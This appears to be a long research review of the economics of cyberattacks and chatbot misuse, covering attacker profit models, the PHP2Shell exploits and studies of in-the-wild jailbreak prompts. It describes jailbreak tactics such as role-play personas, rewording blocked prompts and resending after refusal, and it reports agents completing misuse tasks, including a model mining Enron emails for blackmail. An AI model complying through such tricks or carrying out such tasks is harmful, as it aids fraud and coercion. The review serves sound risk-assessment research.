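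Herley adds that a sign that is right 90% of the time when one person in 100 is profitable would be right only 0.09% of the time when one in 100,000 is. That figure comes from an approximation that breaks down at high probabilities. The full Bayes's theorem gives about 0.9%, which is still far too low for most targeted attacks.

Thieves who get into a bank account also have to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, and Herley argues that recruiting mules limits thieves more than stealing passwords does. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. The published version of the article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, cites estimates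 of worldwide revenue of $10 million for scams in which a "stranded traveller" asks for money and $97 million for fake antivirus software.

These figures are old, and Herley wrote only a sentence or two about ransomware, which later became one of the most lucrative forms of cybercrime. A list of attacks that criminals can't profit from therefore becomes outdated once someone finds a way to profit from one of them.

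The argument also covers only attackers who want money. The published article gives the example of the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into a Twitter account and an iTunes account and then wiped several devices. Honan lost no money directly, and the attackers needed no mules. In AI misuse, the profit condition should help predict the behavior of people who use a model to write scam messages, but it helps very little with someone who wants to hurt people and doesn't mind paying to do it.

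### The work-averse attacker

Even a profitable attacker may have no reason to try anything new. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) note in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that, of about 50,000 software flaws in public databases, only about 100 posed a real risk of attack on the web. They argue that this is because building an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, takes a lot of work at the start, while continuing to use it takes almost none. An attacker who already has a working exploit will therefore keep using it until too few vulnerable machines are left.

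In the model, owners patch vulnerable machines at a steady rate $\lambda$, so a fraction $e^{-\lambda t}$ remains vulnerable after time $t$. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that patching 90% of machines can take more than six months. If it takes exactly six months, a million vulnerable machines become 100,000 after half a year and 10,000 after a year, so a mass attacker can keep profiting from one exploit for a long time.

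For an attacker considering the next exploit, the best time to introduce it is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{C}{r} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}})\,N\right)$$

Here $C$ is the cost of building the exploit, $r$ the revenue per machine, and $N$ the number of machines. The current exploits affect a share $\theta_{\text{old}}$ of the machines, and adding the new one raises this to $\theta_{\text{new}}$. The discount rate $\delta$ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The wait is longer if the exploit costs more to build, and shorter if it affects many machines that the current ones don't or if each machine brings in more revenue.

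A second flaw in the same version of a program exposes no new machines, so $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}}$ and the attacker gains almost nothing by exploiting it. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version. It also predicts that they will prefer easily exploited flaws and usually wait more than 100 days before introducing a new exploit.

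Allodi and colleagues tested this on records from Symantec, a large security company, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. The "two million attack signatures" in their subtitle are about 2.3 million records of paired attacks, in which similar computers received one attack and later another. The data contained 1,573 distinct signatures, and the researchers dropped 112 because each could match more than one flaw.

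They sorted the pairs by what had changed between the two attacks. The model predicts that the second attack will usually exploit the same flaw as the first, sometimes a different flaw in a different version of the program, and almost never a different flaw in the same version. Repeats of the same flaw were the most common for every type of software. Browser plug-ins matched the full predicted order. For servers, the two rarer types were too close in frequency to rank, and for office software neither appeared.

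Internet Explorer was an exception to the pattern, with more attacks on new flaws in the same version than on new flaws in other versions. A single pair of flaws caused this, and removing that pair restored the predicted order. Public exploit code for one flaw was essentially the code for the other, rearranged and with different variable names, so the second exploit took almost no work to build. This explanation relies on a variable already in the model, $C$, which was close to zero for the second exploit, so it is less suspect than most explanations made after seeing an exception.

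The attackers were also slow to switch to new flaws. For about 800 days after an attack, a computer was more likely to receive another attack on the same flaw than an attack on a new one. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

The evidence is better for the general pattern than for the details. The regression explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines attackers hit, so it would be a poor guide to what will happen to any one flaw. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that other explanations could produce the same data. Perhaps only a few people can write exploits and they are busy, or attackers struggle to find suppliers. They doubt the first of these because many sellers compete in underground markets. Which explanation is correct may not matter much to a defender, since the paper's own explanation and both alternatives predict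 that most flaws go unused.

Applied to jailbreaks, the model would predict that most people who misuse a chatbot will copy a prompt that works and keep using it until the developer blocks it, because designing a new one sooner would be wasted effort. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can update a hosted chatbot for everyone at once, leaving no unpatched machines. A blocked prompt may therefore become useless overnight. Copiers would have to switch prompts more often than the attackers in Symantec's data did, and would depend more on whoever supplies new ones.

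### Evidence from machine learning in industry

Attackers of machine learning systems also seem to prefer cheap methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) combines three case studies from practice with a review of recent papers at the leading security conferences. The title refers to calculating which way to change each pixel in an attack. In the phishing case study, web pages that got past a commercial detector used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which anyone with basic image software can do. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to include the attacker's costs in their threat models.

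In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) survey the attacks in the literature and compare them with the limited evidence that anyone has used them. For many of these attacks, they find that a robust model isn't worth its cost and loss of ordinary accuracy, either because the attack is unlikely or because a measure outside the model works better. The break-even rule leads to the same conclusion when the share of attackers is low and there is a cheaper alternative, such as banning accounts. They also identify cases where an organisation does need a robust model.

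In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners to find out how often attacks happen, asking which attacks they had encountered and which worried them. Organisations that had faced threats, or expected to become targets, had put more defences in place. Nothing in the data predicted which organisations had been exposed, so the survey is little help to a company estimating its own risk.

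A survey of 139 practitioners is also too small to measure rare events. If 1% of practitioners had encountered a certain attack, a random sample of that size would include none of them about a quarter of the time (0.99¹³⁹ ≈ 0.25).

### What silence can show

People can report only the attacks they notice, and an attack that fools a classifier may look exactly like ordinary use. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence that attacks are rare when defenders are more likely to notice each attack. If defenders notice half of all attacks, they would miss all of five attacks only about 3% of the time, so a lack of reports is good evidence that there have been fewer than five. If they notice just 1%, they would miss all of a hundred attacks 37% of the time, so a lack of reports is very weak evidence that attacks are rare.

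Herley's distinction helps here because scalable attacks are easy to notice. If nobody has seen a mass campaign against a widely used system, there probably hasn't been one. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that there have been no targeted attacks, because targeted attackers have few victims and good reasons to avoid attention. The Symantec data have the same bias, since they contain only attacks that the company's software recognised on its customers' computers. They are therefore more informative about mass attackers than about a spy agency with a secret exploit.

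A developer searching its logs for jailbreaks may miss the clever ones, because the monitoring that fails to stop them may also fail to record them. One remedy is to have a red team run attacks without warning the people who watch the logs, and count how many attacks those people catch. The resulting detection rate applies to attacks like the red team's, and might be too high for more careful attackers.

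### Falling costs

All these predictions depend on attacks costing something. Herley notes that if attacks cost nothing, the profit condition would rule none of them out and the traditional threat model would return. Similarly, Allodi and colleagues describe the all-powerful attacker as the special case of their model in which a new exploit is free. An economic argument for ignoring an attack therefore depends on an accurate, up-to-date estimate of its cost.

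Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models will lower the cost of attacks, which has protected most people until now. Human attackers look for a difficult flaw in a product with millions of users, because the work has to be profitable. A language model could find thousands of easy flaws in products with only thousands of users each. It could also read the files on each victim's computer and set the ransom based on what it finds, whereas ordinary ransomware makes the same threat to everyone.

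To test the second idea, the researchers gave a language model the public staff emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. With no human help, the model found blackmail material, including an executive's affair with another employee. Herley counted this sort of work as non-scalable because a person used to have to read each victim's mail. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues said that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but that the incentive to use them would grow as models became cheaper.

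In the dog's name example, the result can change sharply if a model can find each name for 5 cents. The campaign then costs $50,000 and makes a profit of $450,000. Even if half the vulnerable users change their passwords, it makes $200,000. 90% of them would have to change their passwords before the attack stopped being profitable.

Easier searching doesn't remove the other obstacles to an attack. The thief still needs money mules, and a bank can still reverse a transfer. Defenders can also use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. But anyone who decided in 2020 that an attack was too laborious to worry about should reassess it, especially if the labour consisted of reading or writing.

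### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, this reasoning was publicly tested by PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at Calif used AI to help build working exploits. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, arranged for the largest web hosts to receive fixes before it published them on October 21. Many people, including Whittaker, expected mass hacking to follow.

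Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell immediately. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by October 22, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. Some attempts came from botnets, networks of hijacked devices that grow by infecting others. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) cites experts who said most of the public exploit code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

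The first solid evidence of success came from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers leave open to attack. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26, one group's decoys and sensors had recorded more than 50,000 exploit requests from over 600 addresses. On separate decoys, the researcher Adel Karimi had recorded 35 successful takeovers. The two counts can't be combined into a success rate because they come from different networks, and Karimi had deliberately made his decoys easy to attack. Early reports can evidently overstate exploitation as well as understate it, since the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

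Real victims appeared within days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting both flaws and gave federal agencies until October 29 to install the fixes, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*. The security company GreyNoise counted at least six successful exploitations, and another company, Dream, described a campaign by a suspected Chinese group. This group had written its own version of the exploit for one make of firewall, with settings for each software version, according to Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. PHP2Shell alone didn't give the attackers full control, so they combined it with a flaw in Linux. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports a total of 25 compromised servers and calls the exploit chain AI-assisted. Two of the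 servers belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government, according to Arghire (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*.

This is roughly what the economic models would predict, since a group with valuable targets paid for a custom exploit and mass attackers didn't. But the attackers behind the millions of early attempts don't look work-averse. Botnet operators probably tried someone else's code everywhere because sending it to a server takes almost no effort, while few built a version that worked reliably because that took much more work. In terms of population vulnerability, there were an enormous number of attempts, each with a tiny chance of success.

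Whittaker credits both the early distribution of fixes and the difficulty of the flaws. Their effects are hard to separate because patching the biggest hosts first removed many of the machines that would have made a reliable exploit worth building. Whittaker also thinks the world was lucky and notes that Amazon had seen some exploitation before the fixes were public, so a few skilled attackers had a head start.

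In late November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that a new flaw had reopened the attack route. On December 3, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response to the original flaws had been an overreaction. That was six weeks after the fixes came out, and the work-averse model predicts that mass attackers will take more than three months to adopt a new exploit, so it was too early to conclude that they never would.

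The cost could also fall suddenly. By late October, the security company Trail of Bits had an exploit that its chief executive, Dan Guido, said worked on ordinary production servers. The company had kept it private. If someone publishes an exploit that works as well, the botnet operators who failed in October can copy it for free, and every server still without the fixes becomes worth attacking.

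## Studying the jailbreak prompts people use

If the work-averse model applies to chatbots, most people who misuse them will copy prompts that others have written. Researchers can look for evidence of this where people post or use jailbreaks. They gather candidate prompts, remove those that aren't jailbreaks, group near-copies, and test a selection on chatbots. A poor choice at any of these steps can distort the result.

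*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the jailbreak prompts people use. It is named after an early jailbreak in which the user asks the model to play a character with no rules.

### Gathering the prompts

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites for sharing prompts, and two existing datasets. They relied mostly on users' tags to pick out 1,405 jailbreaks, about 9% of the total.

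The choice of sources matters because people change where they share jailbreaks. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks each month, but from September the websites supplied more than three quarters. Someone who watched only Reddit might have concluded that people were losing interest in jailbreaks.

The jailbreak prompts people post on forums may differ from the ones they use. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang et al., 2024) therefore searched two large public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. No one had asked the users in either collection to attack the models. WildChat's users, for example, got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

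The researchers started with single-message conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. They gave each prompt to a small model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts whose answers a second classifier labeled harmful. They reasoned that the small model would refuse blunt requests, so any prompt that got through probably contained a trick.

This procedure misses any jailbreak that the moderation filter failed to flag, and it keeps some plain requests that the small model should have refused. It also leaves out all attacks that take several messages, so it can't show whether those are as common as *How (not) to hack AI?* suggested. According to *JailbreakHunter* (2024), jailbreaks are hard to find in chat logs partly because some take several messages and partly because the line between jailbreaks and normal conversation is blurred.

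*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collected 448 prompts from similar forums and websites but dropped those that users had voted down. This suits a study of prompts that work, but it hides how often people fail. When the same researchers asked 92 people to write jailbreaks, the participants produced at least 766 failed attempts, or more than eight each on average.

### Cleaning and grouping

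To check the tags, Shen and colleagues had three people label 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. The three people's agreement score was very high, at 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This score measures how well they agreed with one another, not how often the original tags were right.

People constantly edit and repost jailbreaks, so a raw count of prompts exaggerates the number of different ideas. Shen and colleagues measured how many single-character changes would turn one prompt into another, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters of linked prompts. They found 131 clusters, 90.84% of which had fewer than nine prompts.

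On average, the small groups lasted 42 days and appeared on two sources, posted by two accounts, while the larger groups lasted 208 days and appeared on seven sources, posted by 24 accounts. In Shen and colleagues' tests, prompts from the small groups worked almost as well as those from the large ones, which gives little support to their suggestion that people keep spreading prompts that work. Part of the difference in lifespan also comes from measuring it from a group's first prompt to its last, since a group with more prompts has more chances of including an early one and a late one.

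Comparing prompts by their characters also separates those that use the same tactic in different words. Jiang and colleagues grouped the tactics instead. They read about 200 prompts, identified 35 tactics, and had GPT-4 search the remaining prompts for those tactics and new ones. After merging tactics with similar definitions, they had 5,688 distinct tactics, including changes of writing style, format and fictional setting.

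Researchers found only 510 tactics in an existing set of 666 jailbreaks and concluded that chat logs are the richer source. But their sample from the chat logs was 25 times as large, and a bigger sample will nearly always contain more distinct tactics. The average prompt from the logs combined 6.26 tactics, slightly fewer than the 6.57 in the smaller set. The comparison therefore doesn't show that ordinary users are more inventive than people who post on forums.

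Counting people is harder still. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story requests from a later version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations. They often found nearly identical prompts under different scrambled internet addresses. Several people might have copied the same prompt from a forum, or one person might have switched networks. Deshmukh and colleagues assumed it was usually one person and merged the addresses. Merging them is reasonable for studying how writers revise a story, but in a study of jailbreaks it could erase the copying that the researcher wants to measure.

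### Testing the prompts

Shen and colleagues chose eleven of the larger groups and took five prompts from each: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's policies restricted. They asked every question five times with every prompt, for a total of 13 × 30 × 5 × 11 × 5 = 107,250 tests per model. They counted a response as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of the subject was a failure.

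They also asked the questions with no jailbreak, which turned out to be essential for interpreting the results. These are the success rates for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5:

| Topic | Plain question | With a jailbreak, average | With the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Health advice | 60.0% | 61.6% | 99.3% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
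| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

The jailbreaks made the model much more likely to answer requests about fraud but slightly less likely to answer those about political lobbying, partly because some prompts gave it a character with no interest in writing campaign emails. On average, the model answered 68.5% of requests with jailbreaks and 41% without them.

The other five models had average success rates between 55.5% and 87.0%. Dolly had the highest rate, and this open model has so few safeguards that it answered 85.7% of the plain questions.

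These averages also don't measure how often people's jailbreak attempts succeed, because they give every prompt equal weight. Suppose one jailbreak works 95% of the time and ten people use it once each, while another works 10% of the time and 10,000 people use it once each. The unweighted average is 52.5%, but only about 10% of attempts succeed. Forum collections don't record how many times people used each prompt.

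Yu and colleagues got much lower figures from similar prompts. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and had people grade the answers on four levels, from refusal to detailed response. Across their five categories of jailbreak, the average success rate was between 20% and 29%, even though they counted anything other than a refusal as a success.

The choice of topics can't explain the whole gap. On requests for malware, for example, Yu and colleagues report rates of 26% to 33%, while Shen and colleagues report 54% to 64% for the same three model families. Different model versions are a likely reason. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 much harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5, whereas Shen and colleagues found the two equally vulnerable. Shen and colleagues also drew their main test prompts from groups of prompts that had already spread widely.

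Jiang and colleagues had a language model combine tactics from users' prompts into new prompts, rather than testing the users' prompts as written. The new prompts got GPT-4 to comply with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests, after 8.6 tries on average. Much like FAR.AI's tests in 2026, this measures what someone could do by recombining public tactics. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary users succeed.

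*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six automated graders with human judgments and finds that the choice of grader is also an important source of variation in measured success.

### What later models changed

Shen and colleagues repeated their tests on two later versions of GPT-3.5. They also tried 129 prompts from outside the eleven large groups.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Large groups, average | Large groups, best | Other groups, average | Other groups, best |
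|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

In November, the model was far less likely to answer a question when a well-known jailbreak was added than when the question was asked plainly. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

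The less popular prompts remained more effective. Three still worked more than 80% of the time, and two of those came from Discord. Developers may block the most widely shared prompts first, which would explain this pattern. A developer who tests only popular jailbreaks will overestimate the model's robustness, since here the best popular prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the best less popular one.

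The update was also a big obstacle only to people who pasted the prompts unchanged, and a small one to anyone willing to edit them. Changing 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 85.7%, and it usually took fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original rate.

Newer models have resisted this kind of prompt better. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on WildJailbreak, a set of artificial prompts that Jiang and colleagues built from the tactics they had found. Reported attack success rates ranged from 5% to 31%, depending on the model and its instructions. Claude had the lowest rates, but with the instructions that produced them, it also refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Such refusals are the ordinary error in the break-even rule.

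Separate filters seem to have improved too. In 2023, the best of the three filters that Shen and colleagues tried lowered average attack success by only 9 percentage points. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) finds that nearly every technique tested was caught by at least one filter, and argues that earlier studies may have overestimated practical success by testing models without filters. But a real service may not run the filter that catches a given attack, and stricter filters block more legitimate requests.

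### Watching people try

Collections of finished prompts don't show how people arrived at them. Yu and colleagues gave their 92 participants a single task, getting GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half rated themselves novices at jailbreaking and half experts, and all could try as often as they liked.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly, which never worked. Most of the experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew. Users often succeeded regardless of their expertise, as the paper's abstract says, but the experts got more detailed answers and some novices got nothing. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, which made no statistically significant difference.

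The task was also easy. In the researchers' own tests of forum prompts, requests for misinformation succeeded more often than any other kind. A novice who can get a fake news story from GPT-3.5 might be unable to get a better-protected model to answer a more dangerous request.

Two studies from late 2026 look for the same behaviour in chat logs. Deshmukh and colleagues found that, on sensitive subjects, users' next prompt was the same text resent within two hours 17% of the time after a refusal and 8% of the time after an answer. For the average user, resending got past the refusal about 36% of the time. Among users who tried both, resending worked 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the original one. A study that looked at each conversation separately would miss the prompts resent in new ones.

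They also found that when a series of related story prompts contained a jailbreak, the series began with one 83.1% of the time. They conclude that people usually plan jailbreaks in advance instead of reacting to a refusal. This fits the idea that people copy ready-made prompts, but the grouping method may exaggerate the figure. It compares the prompts' first 300 tokens, so if someone responds to a refusal by pasting a long jailbreak in front of the same request, the method will probably count that as a new series.

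*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) examines whether refusals drive users away. It compares nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, using the LMSYS and WildChat logs for 15 models. In about half of the cases with enough data, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message.

A set of about 30,000 risky conversations with GPT-3.5 seemed to show the opposite. When GPT-3.5 refused, 41% of users' next messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produced the forbidden answer. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Recognisable jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3% of them, compared with 4.6% when the model had answered.

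Persistent users account for much of this. When Kireyev allowed for the same people appearing repeatedly, the standard error of the estimate grew by a factor of 6.55. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 30,000 conversations were only about as informative as 700 independent ones (30,000/6.55²). Still, both studies suggest that persistence is at least as common as ingenuity. A benchmark that tries each prompt once therefore underestimates people who keep retrying.

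### How complicated real jailbreaks are

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied users' ingenuity by measuring the complexity of their messages. They combined six datasets totalling 2.2 million conversations, including some from hacking events where people attack chatbots for practice, and analysed a sample of 103,981. Their 12 measures of complexity included length, variety of words and how well a computer could compress the text.

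Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. Only three of 36 comparisons showed even a small difference, and the largest was in length. A randomly chosen message from a successful jailbreak was longer than one from a normal conversation about 60% of the time. Shen and colleagues found a bigger gap on the forums, where the average jailbreak was one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt.

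The definition of a jailbreak probably explains much of the difference. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic. That would include a conversation in which a user swears at a chatbot and gets an insult back, but probably not one in which a user politely tricks it into writing malware. Mixing the categories this way tends to make them look alike.

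Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical ceiling on how complex human jailbreaks become. The data support only the narrower claim that toxic conversations on these platforms weren't much more complicated than others. Complexity is also a poor measure of effort, since anyone can easily paste in a complicated prompt.

They also found that the models' replies in WildChat became less toxic in June 2023 and stayed that way, which they attribute to model updates. Yet the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. The June update may have made the model less toxic without making it much harder to jailbreak.

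### Prompts that the collections miss

Public forums overrepresent hobbyists. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks in the data of Shen and colleagues, 79% did so only once, and 28 kept posting them for more than 100 days. Chat logs have other biases. Kireyev warns that LMSYS and WildChat attract enthusiasts and testers. People planning a serious crime have an obvious reason to avoid a service that publishes their conversations, but Deshmukh and colleagues note that WildChat may have attracted people who wanted some anonymity for forbidden requests. Researchers would need companies' private records to measure these biases.

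The way researchers collect jailbreaks affects which kinds they find. In the forum sample of Yu and colleagues, 80% of the prompts had the model play a role or imitate another AI. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a contest for recruited attackers in which impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of the attacks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, and 19 of those disguise the text with ciphers. The categories don't match exactly, but training a safeguard only on forum prompts would leave a developer poorly prepared for expert attacks.

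Benchmarks can inherit the same gaps. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) draws its attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The "prevalence" it gives for each attack type is that type's share of the evidence behind the classification, not its share of real attempts.

Some people keep their prompts out of public view. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to repost jailbreaks where developers might see them, and one group of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit. The security company ZeroFox reported in 2026 that a user of a criminal forum had mentioned cheap jailbreaks for sale through Telegram. This claim comes from one anonymous person, but if prompts are sold this way, they would rarely appear in a public collection.

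Other offenders may not need jailbreaks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examines 16,106 listings from three underground forums, where skilled users explained how to run uncensored models on a personal computer. But *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) reports that discussion of special "Dark AI" services on cybercrime forums has declined since early 2024 and has largely been replaced by discussion of jailbreaking mainstream chatbots.

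Surveys can reach people who never post a prompt or share a log. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), about a quarter of the chatbot users surveyed said they had jailbroken one. Such answers depend on people's honesty and on what they think "jailbreaking" means, and few respondents would admit to a crime. Still, the result suggests that the 803 accounts on the forums are a tiny fraction of the people who jailbreak chatbots.

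### From a successful answer to harm

A sample with none of these biases would still measure only what chatbots write. GPT-4 wrote the questions that Shen and colleagues used, so real users may not have wanted the answers. The set includes requests for legal opinions and financial advice, which OpenAI restricted at the time but most people could get elsewhere. The graders checked whether an answer addressed the question, but a fluent answer can still contain instructions that don't work. Someone would also have to do the work of carrying out correct instructions before they caused any damage.

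Tests of AI agents come closer to measuring harm, because agents can act as well as write. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested five agents that operate phone apps. Four completed at least 78% of the misuse tasks in live apps and almost never refused, so their users wouldn't have needed a jailbreak. The testers intercepted the final action in each task, so the results show that the agents could carry out most of the steps. They don't show how many people would ask them to.

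## Describing attackers by skill, motive and resources

To estimate how many people would ask an AI system for harmful help, and what they could do with it, evaluators first need to describe those people. Labels such as "novice" or "sophisticated actor" are too vague to test, because two evaluators could recruit very different people to fit them. A useful profile is specific enough that an evaluator could hire people who match it and test what they can do.

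Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no useful help to "low-skilled cybercriminals". A testable version of the claim would describe someone who wants to make money from stolen passwords and can edit a short program but has never broken into a network. This person copies jailbreaks from forums but can't write them, has $50 and two evenings to spend, and gives up after 20 refusals. An evaluator could recruit 40 people with these skills, give half of them the model, and count how many in each half get into a practice network. If the half with the model does much better, the claim is false.

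| Part of the profile | What to record | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The harm or profit the person wants, and what else would satisfy them | Interviews, court records, what people do with the answers |
| Field skill | The steps of the harm they can carry out unaided | The same task without the model |
| Jailbreak skill | How often they get past safeguards | A forbidden request that takes no expertise to write or judge |
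| Money | What they can spend on accounts, equipment and helpers | Prices in the markets they use |
| Time | Hours they will give to one attempt | Interviews, chat logs |
| Persistence | Refusals or bans they will accept before giving up | Retries in chat logs, including those from new accounts |

Motive is the hardest of the three to reproduce. Paid testers can imitate an attacker's budget or level of skill, but evaluators can't give them an attacker's motive, such as a grudge. The closest substitute is to pay testers to keep trying for as long as a person with a grudge would.

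### Two kinds of skill, and their overlap with intent

Field skill is knowledge of the harmful activity itself, such as how companies run their networks or how viruses grow. Jailbreak skill is the ability to get past a model's safeguards. A single skill rating would hide the difference, because an expert jailbreaker who knows no biology and a virologist who has never written a jailbreak might both score five out of ten. The jailbreaker can get a forbidden answer but can't tell whether it is right or put it into practice. The virologist can ask narrow questions that look like ordinary work, and the model may never refuse them.

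Serious misuse usually requires intent, field skill and a way past the safeguards, all in one person or in people who work together. If $M$ stands for intent to harm, $F$ for field skill and $J$ for jailbreak skill, the number of people with all three among $N$ users is

$$N_{\text{all}} = N \cdot P(M) \cdot P(F \mid M) \cdot P(J \mid M, F)$$

The last two terms are the chance that someone who intends harm has field skill, and the chance that someone with both the intent and the skill can jailbreak the model. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million users intend serious harm, 10,000 have the field skill and 10,000 can jailbreak the model.

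| Situation | People with all three |
|---|---|
| The three traits are unrelated | 0.1 |
| Of those who intend harm, one in ten has field skill, and one in ten of these can jailbreak | 10 |
| Of those who intend harm, one in ten has field skill, and anyone can copy a working jailbreak | 100 |

The averages are the same in the first two rows, but the number of dangerous people differs by a factor of 100. Surveying each trait separately wouldn't reveal this difference. The traits may overlap because people who want to do something tend to learn how, but the overlap could be reduced because long training in a field gives people a career to lose. The available studies mostly observe one trait at a time.

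### People who jailbreak for fun

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. They approached the most active participants in online discussions, then asked each one to suggest others. Eight had doctorates. The interviewees' jobs included research scientist, artist, penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and inventory keeper at a cannabis farm.

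Most of these attackers targeted the models for fun. Many were also curious about what the models could do, or worried about what might happen if nobody exposed their weaknesses. One wanted to show that OpenAI did not have its models under control. Some did this for a living, one hoped to be hired to do it, and others enjoyed the attention their posts received.

They often set themselves goals that sound alarming, such as getting a model to explain how to cook methamphetamine or raise the dead. A researcher who found the methamphetamine request in a chat log might record it as an attempted drug crime. Counting harmful requests therefore overstates the number of people who intend harm, perhaps by a lot.

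Most interviewees, apart from the professionals, estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. Even professional red-teamers at one organisation, who started from an academic framework, ended up building their tools the way Twitter users did. Most participants kept no organised record of their prompts, but they shared them freely. Hobbyists who mean no harm can therefore supply jailbreaks to people who want to cause it. One participant received a complaint that publishing jailbreaks was making them popular.

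Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, partly because they studied people who shared their attacks openly. They acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes, and they chose not to estimate how common each motive was. The study is good evidence that many skilled jailbreakers meant no harm in early 2023, but it provides little evidence about how many others meant harm.

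### Low-skilled criminals

People on cybercrime forums are more likely to intend harm, but many lack hacking skills. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, three researchers collected 97,895 forum threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025. They read 3,203 closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. They found no significant evidence that beginners had used jailbroken "Dark AI" services to learn hacking or build working tools. Beginners could already get ready-made attack scripts, often for free. People who could already program said chatbots saved them time, mostly on ordinary coding.

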